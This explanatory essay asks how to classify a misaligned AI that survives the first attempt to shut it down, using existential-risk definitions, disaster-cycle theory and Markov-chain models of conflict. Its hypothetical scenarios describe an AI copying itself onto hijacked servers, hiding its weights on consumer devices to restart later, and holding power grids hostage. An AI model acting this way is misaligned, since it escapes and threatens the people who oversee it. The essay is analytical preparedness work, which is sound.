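# Ongoing conflict with a persistent AI adversary as an outcome distinct from recovery

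## What recovery means when the cause of the disaster is still active

People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide possible disasters into those humanity could recover from and those it could not. This distinction works well for an asteroid, which strikes once, but less well for an AI system that survives the first attempt to shut it down and keeps acting, because the disaster then has no clear end from which recovery could start. How to describe such an outcome is an open question, and the answer affects how likely the worst outcomes seem and how much is worth spending to prepare for them.

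A misaligned AI tends to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. This can happen because developers gave the system a goal that only approximates the one they had in mind, or because the system learned the wrong lesson from its training. As an example of the second cause, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin from a fixed spot and kept going to that spot after researchers moved the coin.

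### Existential catastrophe and loss of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" to this field in 2002 and revised his definition in 2012. In the later version, quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, an existential risk threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he sorts these catastrophes into three kinds: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is fixed in a form with little or no value. Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future, would usually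 count as unrecoverable dystopia.

Some critics object to the word "unrecoverable", but all of these definitions include some idea of lasting loss. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, classifies a global collapse that later reversed as a global catastrophe, not an existential one. Ord loosens the requirement a little. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm. People in the middle of a long conflict with an AI would have trouble telling whether they had already passed that point or would ever reach it.

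AI researchers and governments more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Report concentrates on active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, and mostly sets aside passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Active loss of control would require an AI with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The capabilities the Report lists include persistence, such as an AI copying itself to new hardware or deterring people who try to regain control. As of February 2026, the Report assessed that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings.

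Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a sceptical review from October 2026, found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommended that institutions keep monitoring the capabilities that could enable them. The discussion of surviving AIs therefore covers what would follow if an AI outlasted the first response, not how likely that is.

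The Report's definition covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. These call for different preparations, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a taxonomy on the distinction, but nobody can apply it while the struggle is going on. A government that has fought for a year without regaining control may be facing either case, and the two could look identical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) fits this situation better because it describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People can recognise the lack of a clear path at the time, but they can establish impossibility only afterwards, if at all.

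It also matters what people have lost control of, which in the Report's wording is the AI systems. A few thousand stray copies on hijacked computers might therefore qualify as a loss of control if rounding them up were difficult enough, even while humans still controlled every parliament, bank and power station. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can also lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, the disruption could leave a payments network that neither people nor AI systems can operate.

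### Shock, response, recovery

Disaster planners have an older vocabulary, developed mainly for earthquakes, floods and storms. A shock hits, emergency services respond, and then people rebuild. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has standard definitions for the last two steps. Its *Response* (2017) defines response as what people do just before, during or right after a disaster to save lives and meet basic needs. Its *Recovery* (2017) defines recovery as restoring or improving the livelihoods, health, assets and systems of the affected community.

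What may be the first formal version of the sequence dates from 1977, when J. Eugene Haas, Robert Kates and Martyn Bowden described the course of events after a disaster as "ordered, knowable, and predictable". CSULB's *The Disaster Cycle*, a lecture page from California State University, Long Beach, sets out their four stages:

- emergency response, with search and rescue, medical care and temporary shelter;
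- restoration, when crews patch up power and water lines and people go back to work;
- reconstruction, when economic activity returns to its earlier level;
- commemorative reconstruction, when a society tries to improve on what it had and builds its memorials.

Haas and his co-authors also proposed that each stage lasts about ten times as long as the one before, so one week of response would be followed by ten weeks of restoration and a hundred of reconstruction. Later researchers criticized the factor of ten as false precision and objected that the stages overlap, which the 1977 book had already conceded. UNDRR also notes that the division between response and recovery "is not clear-cut". *Stop going around in circles* (2021) records a more basic criticism, that the "disaster cycle" is too simple and typically starts from a disaster "event".

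That complaint comes close to the first of the sequence's two assumptions, which is that the hazard ends. Hazards can return before repairs are finished. In Haiti, reconstruction after the magnitude 7.0 earthquake of 2010 was still in dispute when a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and Hurricane Grace struck in 2021. Even so, each earthquake stopped, and rebuilding made sense for a time afterwards. Engineers sometimes include the assumption in their definitions. For example, one glossary entry in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a 2021 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines survivability as a system's ability to minimise the impact of "a finite-duration disturbance".

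The other assumption is that the hazard does not react to the repair. Rebuilding in Haiti did not cause the second earthquake or affect where it struck. Planners can therefore study the last earthquake, tighten the building code and expect the next one to do less damage.

Computer security has already had to give up both assumptions. Its standard term for the most capable kind of attacker is "advanced persistent threat", which NIST's glossary describes as an adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. NIST's 2021 guide starts from the premise that "the adversary will breach defenses and establish a long-term presence". It then covers how an organisation can keep its essential work going anyway, in a degraded condition if necessary. According to NIST, such a presence can hide in places such as the firmware that runs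 before a computer's operating system loads, the tools that programmers use to build software, or the design of a chip. Defenders may take months or years to find it, or may never find it.

This is the nearest existing model for an AI that survives, but it applies only in part. NIST mainly has in mind attackers who are people or states. They have budgets and other priorities, and they target organisations inside a society that mostly still works. An AI loose in many countries at once could also threaten the surrounding society, including the suppliers and police that a hacked company would normally turn to for help.

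Containment means keeping the AI from acting freely without having removed it. Elimination means removing every copy that works or could be revived. Gruetzemacher points out that the hazard may not end when data centres, networks or power are shut down, because this may stop an AI from acting while leaving it dormant or confined. Restoring that infrastructure is part of the repair, as it would be after an earthquake, but if the authorities do so before they have dealt with the AI, they face the original hazard again.

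Gruetzemacher uses a thought experiment to challenge the assumption that the hazard does not react. An AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on many consumer devices, together with a small program that monitors the news. When the news indicates that governments are recovering and relaxing their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI, which now has information about why its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher admits that the computation might be excessive and very slow, and the AI would first need credentials for all those devices, so the scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast. It also applies only to an AI that works against the response. If several AI systems have merely fallen into a harmful feedback loop, the trouble stops once engineers break the links between them, and the ordinary disaster sequence applies reasonably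 well.

According to Gruetzemacher, recovery can begin once the AI is contained, even if it survives, though the work would be harder and less certain to succeed. Authorities could keep some emergency measures in place indefinitely, or replace the affected networks and computers outright, which would give them nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to go that far unless the damage had approached an existential scale. A society could therefore achieve much of its recovery (the restoration of institutions, services and human control) without eliminating the AI.

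### One scenario, continued three ways

Suppose a company runs a misaligned model as a workforce of software agents, and the agents copy the model onto rented and hijacked servers in forty countries before anyone notices. Governments and cloud providers then cut network links, close whole data centres and wipe the machines. After three weeks they have removed the AI from nine in ten of the data centres it had reached. Hospitals reopen their booking systems, banks work through their backlogs, and ministers begin to talk about rebuilding. On the planners' timeline, response is over and restoration has begun. In week five a shipping firm restores its records from a backup that contains a copy of the model. Investigators soon find more copies, some running on badly maintained servers and others stored as inactive files.

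The company's model is now a persistent AI adversary, meaning a misaligned AI system, or a population of them, that keeps acting against human control after the first response. The table names three of the possible outcomes. The terms are not established, so these are working definitions. "Endemic" comes from the study of disease and "stalemate" from chess and war, and neither has an agreed meaning for AI.

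| State | Who controls what | How much harm continues | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contested state:** an active struggle over control of important systems whose outcome is undecided | Humans hold some important systems and the AI holds others; some change hands, and some work for nobody | High and uneven, with damage from the defence on top of damage from the attack | Elimination, permanent disempowerment, or a settling into one of the other two states |
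| **Endemic state:** the adversary survives at a level that repeated removal keeps down but does not end, while humans still govern | Humans run nearly everything important; the AI has scattered footholds | Lower and fairly steady, plus the standing cost of removal | Removal that outpaces copying until no copy is left, or a resurgence |
| **Stalemate:** each side can hurt the other, and neither expects to gain by pressing further | Each side holds something that the other cannot take at an acceptable price | Little from day to day, with a large sudden loss always possible | A shift in the balance, a mistake, or a settlement |

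One conflict may fit different rows in different countries, and it may move from row to row over time.

In the contested version, the surviving copies get back into important systems. They take over the management software of two large cloud providers and, through it, the scheduling of several ports. Within a month the defenders have won back the ports but lost a payments network. The defenders cause some of the damage themselves, because customers also lose each data centre that is cut off to keep the AI from using it. No one can tell who is winning. Gruetzemacher considers similar circumstances, in which containment holds off the worst for a time but the AI keeps trying to usurp human authority. People often dismiss such circumstances as unrealistic, Gruetzemacher remarks, because humans would have no chance against a real superintelligence. The dismissal is fair if the AI really is that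 far ahead. A contested state requires the two sides to be more evenly matched, perhaps because the AI is strong at breaking into computers but still depends on power stations and chip factories that humans run.

Convergence Analysis distinguishes the risk of an existential catastrophe from the catastrophe itself. A contested state, however bad it gets, counts as a risk because humanity could still lose its long-term potential but has not yet lost it.

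In the endemic version, defenders keep the copies away from anything important but cannot find them all. Each month they clean about 5,000 machines and the AI spreads to about 5,000 more. Courts, elections and the power grid still function. People lose money to fraud, put up with occasional outages, fund the removal teams, and no longer dare connect many useful things to a network. Most of them would probably say they had recovered, and they would be right about institutions and services. But the balance between cleaning and spreading holds only while conditions stay the same. A cut in the removal budget, a copy that is better at hiding, or cheaper hardware for the copies to run on could upset it, and might bring back the contested state.

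A stalemate requires the AI to have something to threaten with. For example, it might have hidden access to the control systems of several national power grids, while governments know which data centres it depends on and could destroy them. Governments hold off because they fear a blackout, and the AI holds off because the process that selects its actions ranks an attack below staying put. The main practical difference from the endemic version is that removal teams stop work, because removing copies would now set off the harm that everyone is trying to avoid. The stalemate could last until engineers find and close the hidden access, or until the AI secures its own power supply. It could also end far more abruptly if one side mistook an ordinary power cut for an attack.

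A stalemate might also become an existential catastrophe without further fighting. Ord holds, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then merely locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is irrevocably giving up further technological progress. Suppose the truce required humans never to build large computers again. If the truce were permanent and much of humanity's potential depended on such computers, then even with every government still in office, an existential catastrophe would already have happened by Ord's definition.

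## Whether disasters divide into recoverable and unrecoverable

People living under a truce with an AI adversary could not tell whether it had deprived humanity of most of its future, because that depends on how long the truce lasts and what it prevents. Given this uncertainty, a definition of existential catastrophe can be based either on the value an event actually destroys, which may take centuries to find out, or on how much the event reduces the value people could reasonably expect.

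### Value lost and expected value lost

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares definitions of the term. Extinction alone is too narrow for her purposes because it leaves out cases such as a permanent world dictatorship, but she uses it to measure the value of humanity's future, which is whatever the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On an ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. On an ex ante definition, the event causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value, which is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability.

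Greaves imagines an AI-assisted dictatorship that takes over the world and looks very likely to be permanent. Anyone speaking soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe. They would be right under the ex ante definition, whatever happened later, but might be wrong under the ex post definition, because the takeover would not count as one if the regime fell after twenty years. People have a reason to prevent such takeovers under either definition, because the *risk* of a catastrophe is a matter of probability under both.

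An unfinished conflict is harder to classify. In Greaves's example the dictators have already won, and the only doubt is whether their victory will last. In a contested state nobody has won yet, and the chance of a good outcome could be almost anything. Greaves's ex ante condition is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$E[V]-E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V]-E_X[V])$$

where $E[V]$ is expected value before the event, $E_C[V]$ is expected value given the effects of the event, $E_X[V]$ is the same for immediate extinction, and $\alpha$ is the "large fraction". Suppose the future is worth 100 if humans keep control and nothing if they lose it for good, and that before the outbreak they had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it. The AI survives the first response, and the chance drops to 30 per cent. Expected value has gone from 90 to 30, a loss of two-thirds. Greaves leaves $\alpha$ vague on purpose and suggests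 that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would both be reasonable. At 50 per cent, the AI's survival was an existential catastrophe. At 90 per cent it was not, and on the ex post definition nobody can say until the conflict is over.

The odds in a war can also shift back and forth. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed defining an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value. The definition was meant to handle cases such as a dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Such a regime seems to be an existential catastrophe because people should strive to avoid it, but the label seems odd if humanity then escapes. Under the definition, entering the regime is one existential catastrophe and losing the last hope of escape is another. An escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected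 value. In a contested state, the chance of keeping control might fall from 90 per cent to 30, rise to 75 when the defenders win back the cloud providers, and fall to 20 when they lose the power grid. With $\alpha$ at 50 per cent, that makes two existential catastrophes with a eucatastrophe in between, while the war is still going on. The definition is consistent, but it labels each change in the odds, whereas planners wanted a name for the situation.

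Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She adds this condition to exclude an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of suffering people this century and everything then returns to normal. It would also exclude a dreadful ten-year war with an AI that humans won outright. If "permanent" means that the loss turns out to last, we can again apply the definition only in hindsight. But "permanent" can also mean that the outlook for every later date worsens on the day the AI survives. The conflict in the example would meet that version, because a 70 per cent chance of having lost control for good is as bad for the year 2500 as for 2050.

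In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship's inner circle knows that nobody can overthrow it, while everyone else supports a resistance movement and keeps hoping. If the secret came out, people's expectations would collapse, but the catastrophe would already have happened. Greaves therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which shifts probabilities according to what an event would cause and ignores what it would be evidence of. By the same reasoning, if engineers discover in the third year of a conflict that the AI has copies in chips nobody can replace, the loss dates from when the copies got in. Greaves doubts that confusing the discovery of a catastrophe with its cause would distort anyone's spending, since an inquiry that might bring bad news might also bring good, but an agency that had already announced victory might still be reluctant to fund one.

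Definitions based on humanity's potential, like Ord's, depend on what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling leaves humanity's potential intact, which Greaves thinks is plainly the wrong result. If it means how well things would go if humanity did the best it could, many catastrophes no longer count, since they are catastrophes only because humanity will not do its best. A persistent AI adversary could easily produce such a case. If governments could eliminate it by replacing every affected machine in the same month, but never agreed to do so, humanity would have lost no potential under this definition. Greaves concludes that the sensible meaning of potential is expected value.

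### Where recovery begins

If a 1 per cent chance of escape is too small to make a dictatorship recoverable, the definition needs a threshold for what chance would be large enough. The EA Forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) argues that there is no natural place to set one. Some setbacks reduce the chance of a good long-term future a lot and others reduce it a little. On a probabilistic reading of "unrecoverable", even the 2008 financial crisis was unrecoverable to a small degree in the model that Arepo later sketched. Estimates of humanity's present prospects are also so uncertain that it might already be below the threshold. And since disasters differ in how likely they are and how easily people can prevent them, anyone setting priorities has to estimate expected value whichever side of the threshold a disaster falls on.

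Arepo separately argues against the literal reading. In the usual examples of unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, humanity is stuck on Earth until something kills it, so most of the loss comes from dying out early, and "premature extinction" would describe it well enough. Arepo allows an exception for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death. AI makes this exception harder to set aside. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) mentions a misaligned superintelligence that takes power and conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Those humans and their descendants might survive for a very long time but would still have lost nearly everything that the word "unrecoverable" was meant to cover. The literal argument is therefore weaker for AI than for nuclear war or exhausted coal seams, though the probabilistic argument applies to AI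 just as well.

The word "recovery" causes trouble of its own. Arepo found writers on civilisational collapse using it for at least three goals:

- getting industry back;
- getting back to roughly present-day technology;
- getting back to a space programme that could settle other worlds.

Even "present-day technology" is hard to identify, because a rebuilding society would develop things in a different order and might never pass through a stage that resembled the present. For people who care mainly about the very long term, Arepo would replace all three with the question of how likely civilisation is to reach the stars, allowing for one or more further collapses on the way.

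Few governments would accept that as their definition of recovery. A health minister whose hospitals have lost their records wants to know when the records will be back. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions. Arepo's question makes its assumptions clear, but it would be a poor guide for the minister. If the AI survives, it helps to specify what has recovered, because institutions, services and human control need not return together.

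### Two categories, none, or three

One response is to keep the two categories and describe the conflict as undecided. On this view, the future will go one way or the other, and our not knowing which does not create a third outcome. Bostrom's early typology, *Existential Risks*, used this division, grading the intensity of a risk as either "endurable" or "terminal". MacAskill and Assadi quote a condition he later added, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If every war with an AI ended in either the AI's elimination or humanity's permanent disempowerment, the condition would hold, and planners could learn most of what they needed to know about the long-term stakes from the probability of losing.

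Some conflicts may never be decided, or may end somewhere between recovery and permanent failure to recover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a dictatorship that lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A stalemate with an AI could in principle last as long, so calling it "undecided" would misleadingly suggest a wait of reasonable length. Every generation during the stalemate would have to decide what to do about it, and knowing that the outcome was still open would not help them.

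Arepo's argument points towards dropping the categories and using expected value throughout. MacAskill and Assadi give a case where sorting futures into catastrophes and everything else leads to a bad decision. In their example, governments can remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for ever. Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours the world government. But if a future with neither problem is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

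The best reply to Arepo is that expected value measures how bad a situation is but may leave out what kind of situation it is. Suppose that in a contested state humans have a 60 per cent chance of securing a future worth 100, while a stalemate that is certain to last for ever gives them a future worth 60. Both have an expected value of 60, but the removal teams should probably work faster in the contested state and stop in the stalemate. A defender of expected value would rightly say that people should compare actions, not situations. But to compare actions they must predict how each one would play out, which depends on whether they are in a war or a truce, so the calculation still needs the categories. Arepo might accept this, having objected only to categories that mark differences of degree, like hills and mountains, rather than differences of kind, like plants and animals.

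That leaves adding a category. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have already put one between minor incidents and the end of humanity. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation*, which does some harm but is relatively easy to contain;
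- *Bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- *Strict* loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues place scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from taking further harmful actions. They used the same cost figure for both measures, so every scenario scores as high on persistence as on severity, and their graph cannot represent an AI that did little harm but never went away. They acknowledge that the measures can differ but argue that the two are close to equivalent for these 12 scenarios, which may well be true. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A contested state would be Bounded if the defenders eventually contained the AI and might be Strict if they never did, so even with the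 middle category, classifying it requires knowing how the conflict ends.

A critic of new categories can also point out that the field already has many. Michael Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* shows how far these overlap. For example, some existential catastrophes would not be global catastrophes in the usual sense, because they would not suddenly increase deaths or economic damage. A third category defined only as "neither recovered nor lost" would contain whatever the others left out.

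So a new category should be added only if its members are likely to develop in similar ways and call for actions that other cases do not. "Chronic illness" meets both conditions. A doctor who diagnoses diabetes knows which complications to look for, and diabetes requires a kind of continuing care that a broken leg does not.

"Undecided" is not a useful category, because a contested state and a stalemate may both be undecided but lead to different things and call for nearly opposite measures. "Ongoing conflict" is more useful. Whenever a persistent AI adversary remains, it may get back into important systems, and repairs may help it do so. Engineers therefore have to check backups for copies of it before restoring them, a precaution that repairs after a flood don't require. Someone also has to remain able to shut down networks again after the emergency appears to be over. Ongoing conflicts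 vary more in length, since a contested state might be over in a month and an endemic one could last for decades. The narrower terms "contested", "endemic" and "stalemated" are more informative, because each state has its own likely endings and requires different instructions for the removal teams.

These labels describe what the adversary is doing now, while "recoverable" and "unrecoverable" describe what humanity can still get back. One conflict can have a label of each kind, so the two kinds don't necessarily belong in the same list.

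### A stalemate that never ends

A permanent truce that bars humans from building large computers would resemble what Bostrom called "plateauing", in which progress levels off far below technological maturity. Aird notes that plateauing could happen without much death or economic damage. The conflict would be ongoing, and if the ban held humanity back enough, the outcome would also be unrecoverable.

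How much is enough matters a great deal for whether to accept the truce. MacAskill and Assadi provide a formula that separates the two considerations. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript $b$ for the baseline and $x$ for the action under consideration. Treating a catastrophe as worth zero, the gain from the action is

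$$(P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The left term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the right term is the change in how good the surviving future is. Suppose fighting on gives humans a 70 per cent chance of a future worth 100, while the truce gives them a 95 per cent chance of one worth 60. The truce gains 25 from safety and loses 38 from the ban, so they should fight on. If the ban leaves a future worth 80, the loss is only 19 and they should sign. The two options are equally good when that future is worth about 74. A loss of 40 per cent is not an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds, so someone following Maxipok would sign whether the future under the ban was worth 60 or 80.

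These numbers are invented, and negotiators would not have better ones. They would know, though, that they were in a stalemate and that a truce with no expiry date might settle the question permanently. MacAskill and Assadi suggest putting reauthorisation clauses into major treaties so that temporary decisions do not become permanent by default. A truce that lapsed unless both sides renewed it every twenty years would leave some chance of lifting the ban later. Each renewal date would also be dangerous, and it is not obvious how anyone would enforce such a clause against an AI.

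Even without a treaty, humans might gradually stop building large computers because each attempt brings a blackout. Greaves's definition requires an event, and she says it is natural not to count humanity's never settling space as one. A limit that people drifted into would be the same kind of loss, with no date on which it occurred. The stalemate itself, however, would be visible throughout to anyone who asked why nobody built large computers any more.

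### An endemic AI no worse than crime

At the other extreme, imagine that the AI survives on scattered machines and costs the world about as much each year as one of the more common kinds of fraud. Removal teams keep it at that level but never eliminate it. Industry is running and technology is back at its earlier level, so humanity has recovered by two of the three standards that Arepo found. The third depends on whether people are still willing to run a space programme on networked computers. If the AI is likely to stay as it is, expected value has hardly changed. Society has recovered for most purposes, even though the conflict continues.

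The degrees proposed by Stix and colleagues do not fit this case. The AI is too hard to get rid of for Deviation, does too little damage for Bounded loss of control and falls far short of Strict. Their cost threshold is also a poor fit, because it was designed for events rather than ongoing conditions. They separate Deviation from the more serious degrees at about $1.4 billion, a figure based on one that the US government used to identify national-level events. If losses were added up over time, an AI that cost $300 million a year would cross that line during its fifth year without having changed.

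Some surviving AIs that are no worse than crime should be treated as crime and left to the police. Societies have never eliminated theft, and nobody describes them as being in an unresolved conflict with it. If the copies of an AI run an old model that cannot improve, and the likely next step is more of the same fraud, then existing measures against fraud are the right response and a special category would add nothing.

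Another population of copies might do the same harm this year but also be able to train a better successor once it had enough hardware. It might then return to the contested state. Defenders would have to monitor the copies' capabilities as well as their thefts, and might want to control the sale of certain chips, which ordinary fraud policing does not require. "Endemic" therefore passes the test for this population but not for the old model, even though both cause the same annual losses. Stix and colleagues make a similar point when they move from classifying incidents to preparing for them. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, what they need to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Preparedness would then mean holding that state in "perennial suspension" with monitoring, limits on what AI systems can affect, and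 emergency plans. They are describing a danger that has not yet materialised, but much the same work would be needed to stop an endemic AI from returning to the contested state.

Present harm is therefore a poor basis for classifying a surviving AI, though it is the easiest thing to measure. A government that treated the more dangerous population as ordinary crime would probably base its removal budget on the previous year's losses and cut it after a few years of low losses.

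## How an unresolved conflict enters a risk estimate

A government dealing with a surviving AI needs to know roughly how likely the conflict is to end, and in whose favour. So do people who estimate existential risk, because some of the disasters they consider could still be under way at the end of the period their estimate covers. The simplest tool for this is a Markov chain.

### Chains and absorbing states

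A Markov chain is a list of states with the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, or of staying put, in one time step. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) illustrates the idea with equipment that can be operational, failed or in repair. In a similar example, a machine can be working, in repair or scrapped, and each step is a year. A working machine has a 90 per cent chance of working next year, a 9 per cent chance of being in repair and a 1 per cent chance of being scrapped. For a machine in repair, the chances are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Multiplying and adding these probabilities gives a machine that works today an 88 per cent chance of working in two years and a little over a 2 per cent chance of having been scrapped.

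The scrapheap is an absorbing state, because no machine comes back from it. It is the only absorbing state here, so every machine gets there eventually, however good the repair shop is. In a Markov chain, a machine's prospects depend only on its current state, so a machine that has broken down six times has the same prospects as one that never has, as long as both are working today. A real machine's history does affect its prospects, and a modeller who wants to account for that has to add states, such as "working, but repaired before".

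Arepo used chains of this kind to estimate civilisation's chance of becoming interstellar after a catastrophe, allowing for further collapses. In the simplest version, the cyclical model, civilisation can be extinct, struggling to survive, preindustrial, industrial, in a "time of perils", multiplanetary or interstellar. The time of perils starts when people can build weapons capable of destroying civilisation, and lasts until they have self-sustaining settlements that could outlive a disaster on Earth. A nuclear war might return civilisation to the preindustrial state, and it would then have to industrialise and face the same dangers again. Arepo treats interstellar civilisation as permanently safe, so the chain has two absorbing states, extinction and interstellar civilisation.

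In the cyclical model, every civilisation has the same odds as its predecessors. Arepo's decay model varies the odds with the number of collapses that have already happened. Each civilisation uses up the most accessible coal, ores and phosphorus, so the next may progress more slowly. In a later essay, Arepo supposes an annual collapse risk of 0.3 per cent throughout the time of perils. A civilisation that needed 120 years to get through would have about a 70 per cent chance of doing so. If scarcer resources made its successor take four times as long, the successor's chance would be 24 per cent.

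The third model looks at the time of perils in more detail and measures it in years of progress, so it can include small setbacks. If the annual risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2 per cent, a depression that sets progress back ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe before civilisation reaches other planets. If such a catastrophe would cut the chance of long-term success by a fifth, the depression reduces the future's expected value by 0.4 per cent. Arepo offered these as toy numbers, along with an early guess, not to be taken too seriously, that falling back into a later time of perils would be about half as bad as extinction.

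AI fits poorly into all three models, as Arepo admits. Arepo treats it crudely, partly on purpose, because other people had studied it more and users could enter their own estimates. Misaligned AI is given as an example of something as bad as extinction, so the two share a state. A persistent AI adversary that humanity has neither beaten nor lost to has no state of its own, so a world with one would count as being in the time of perils, like the world today. If the stalemate lasted until the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, it would then count as extinction, and the chain would show nothing unusual before then.

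### Two ways out of a conflict

A chain that includes the conflict is easy to build. The present state is "conflict", and it has two absorbing exits. One is elimination of the adversary, and the other is defeat, meaning permanent disempowerment or extinction. Each year the conflict ends in elimination with probability $r$, ends in defeat with probability $l$, and otherwise continues. These probabilities are hazard rates, meaning that each is the chance of an event in a given year if the conflict has lasted until then.

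Let $D$ be the chance that humans are eventually defeated. They can lose this year, with probability $l$. Or the conflict can go on, with probability $1-r-l$, in which case they start next year exactly where they started this one, and their chance of eventual defeat is still $D$. So

$$D = l + (1-r-l)D, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D=\frac{l}{l+r}.$$

The average length $T$ comes out the same way. The conflict takes up this year, and with probability $1-r-l$ it then has another $T$ years to run on average:

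$$T = 1 + (1-r-l)T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{1}{l+r}.$$

If humans have a 10 per cent chance each year of eliminating the AI and a 5 per cent chance of being defeated by it, they eventually lose one conflict in three. Conflicts last 6.7 years on average, but each has an 85 per cent chance of continuing for another year, so about one in five (0.85^10 ≈ 0.2) is still unresolved after ten years.

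The probability that humans lose depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were ten times smaller, humans would still lose a third of the time, but the average conflict would last 67 years and 86 per cent of conflicts would be unresolved after ten years. Better defences help in this model by raising $r$ or lowering $l$.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to model an AI agent working on a task, as a chain with a success exit and a failure exit. It estimates the probabilities from records of agents' actions and tests statistically whether the no-memory assumption fits those records. Nobody has records of wars with AI systems, so $r$ and $l$ are guesses and the no-memory assumption is untested for such wars.

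For chains with more states, *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the standard method. The matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states, and $R$ holds the probabilities of moving from those states to each absorbing state. Then $N=(I-Q)^{-1}$ gives the average time spent in each non-absorbing state, and $NR$ gives the chance of ending in each absorbing state. In the two-exit model, $Q$ is the single number $1-r-l$, and the formulas reduce to the ones above.

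The larger version can treat contested and endemic conflicts as separate states. Suppose that each year a contested conflict has a 10 per cent chance of ending in the AI's elimination, a 5 per cent chance of ending in human defeat and a 20 per cent chance of becoming endemic. An endemic conflict has a 2 per cent chance each year of ending in the AI's elimination and a 3 per cent chance of becoming contested again because the AI surges back. Humans cannot lose directly from the endemic state, but their chance of eventual defeat is still 13 per cent, compared with 22 per cent from the contested state.

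Eliminating an AI adversary may also be less final than it is in the model, because society can still build another. Suppose humans have a one-in-three chance of losing each conflict, and after each victory they are equally likely to reach lasting safety or face another outbreak. Their chance of eventual defeat, counted from the start of the first conflict, rises from one third to one half.

### When elimination is out of reach

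Suppose nobody can find the last copies, so $r$ is zero, but the AI is weak and the chance of defeat is only 0.5 per cent a year. The formula then gives $D=1$, which means defeat is certain, although it takes 200 years on average. The chance of having lost is 22 per cent after 50 years and 39 per cent after 100.

Defeat is eventually certain in this model because it is the only way out of the conflict. *SafetyDrift* also has a single absorbing state, in its case an AI agent breaking a safety rule, so it calculates the chance of a violation within a set number of steps rather than whether one ever happens. The same approach makes sense here because a government can use a 22 per cent chance of defeat in 50 years, whereas defeat would still be eventually certain if the risk were a hundred times smaller.

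The certainty of eventual defeat also depends on the risk never fading away. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which is about robots that can get stuck in states they cannot undo, explains that getting stuck becomes certain in the long run if the risk at each step stays above some fixed level greater than zero. This conclusion fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the 0.5 per cent annual chance of defeat falls by a fiftieth of its value every year, to 0.49 per cent in the second year and so on, the chance of *ever* losing is only 22 per cent, about what the constant rate produces in its first 50 years. After a few decades of peace, it would be hard to tell whether the risk was constant or falling.

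### If the rates drift

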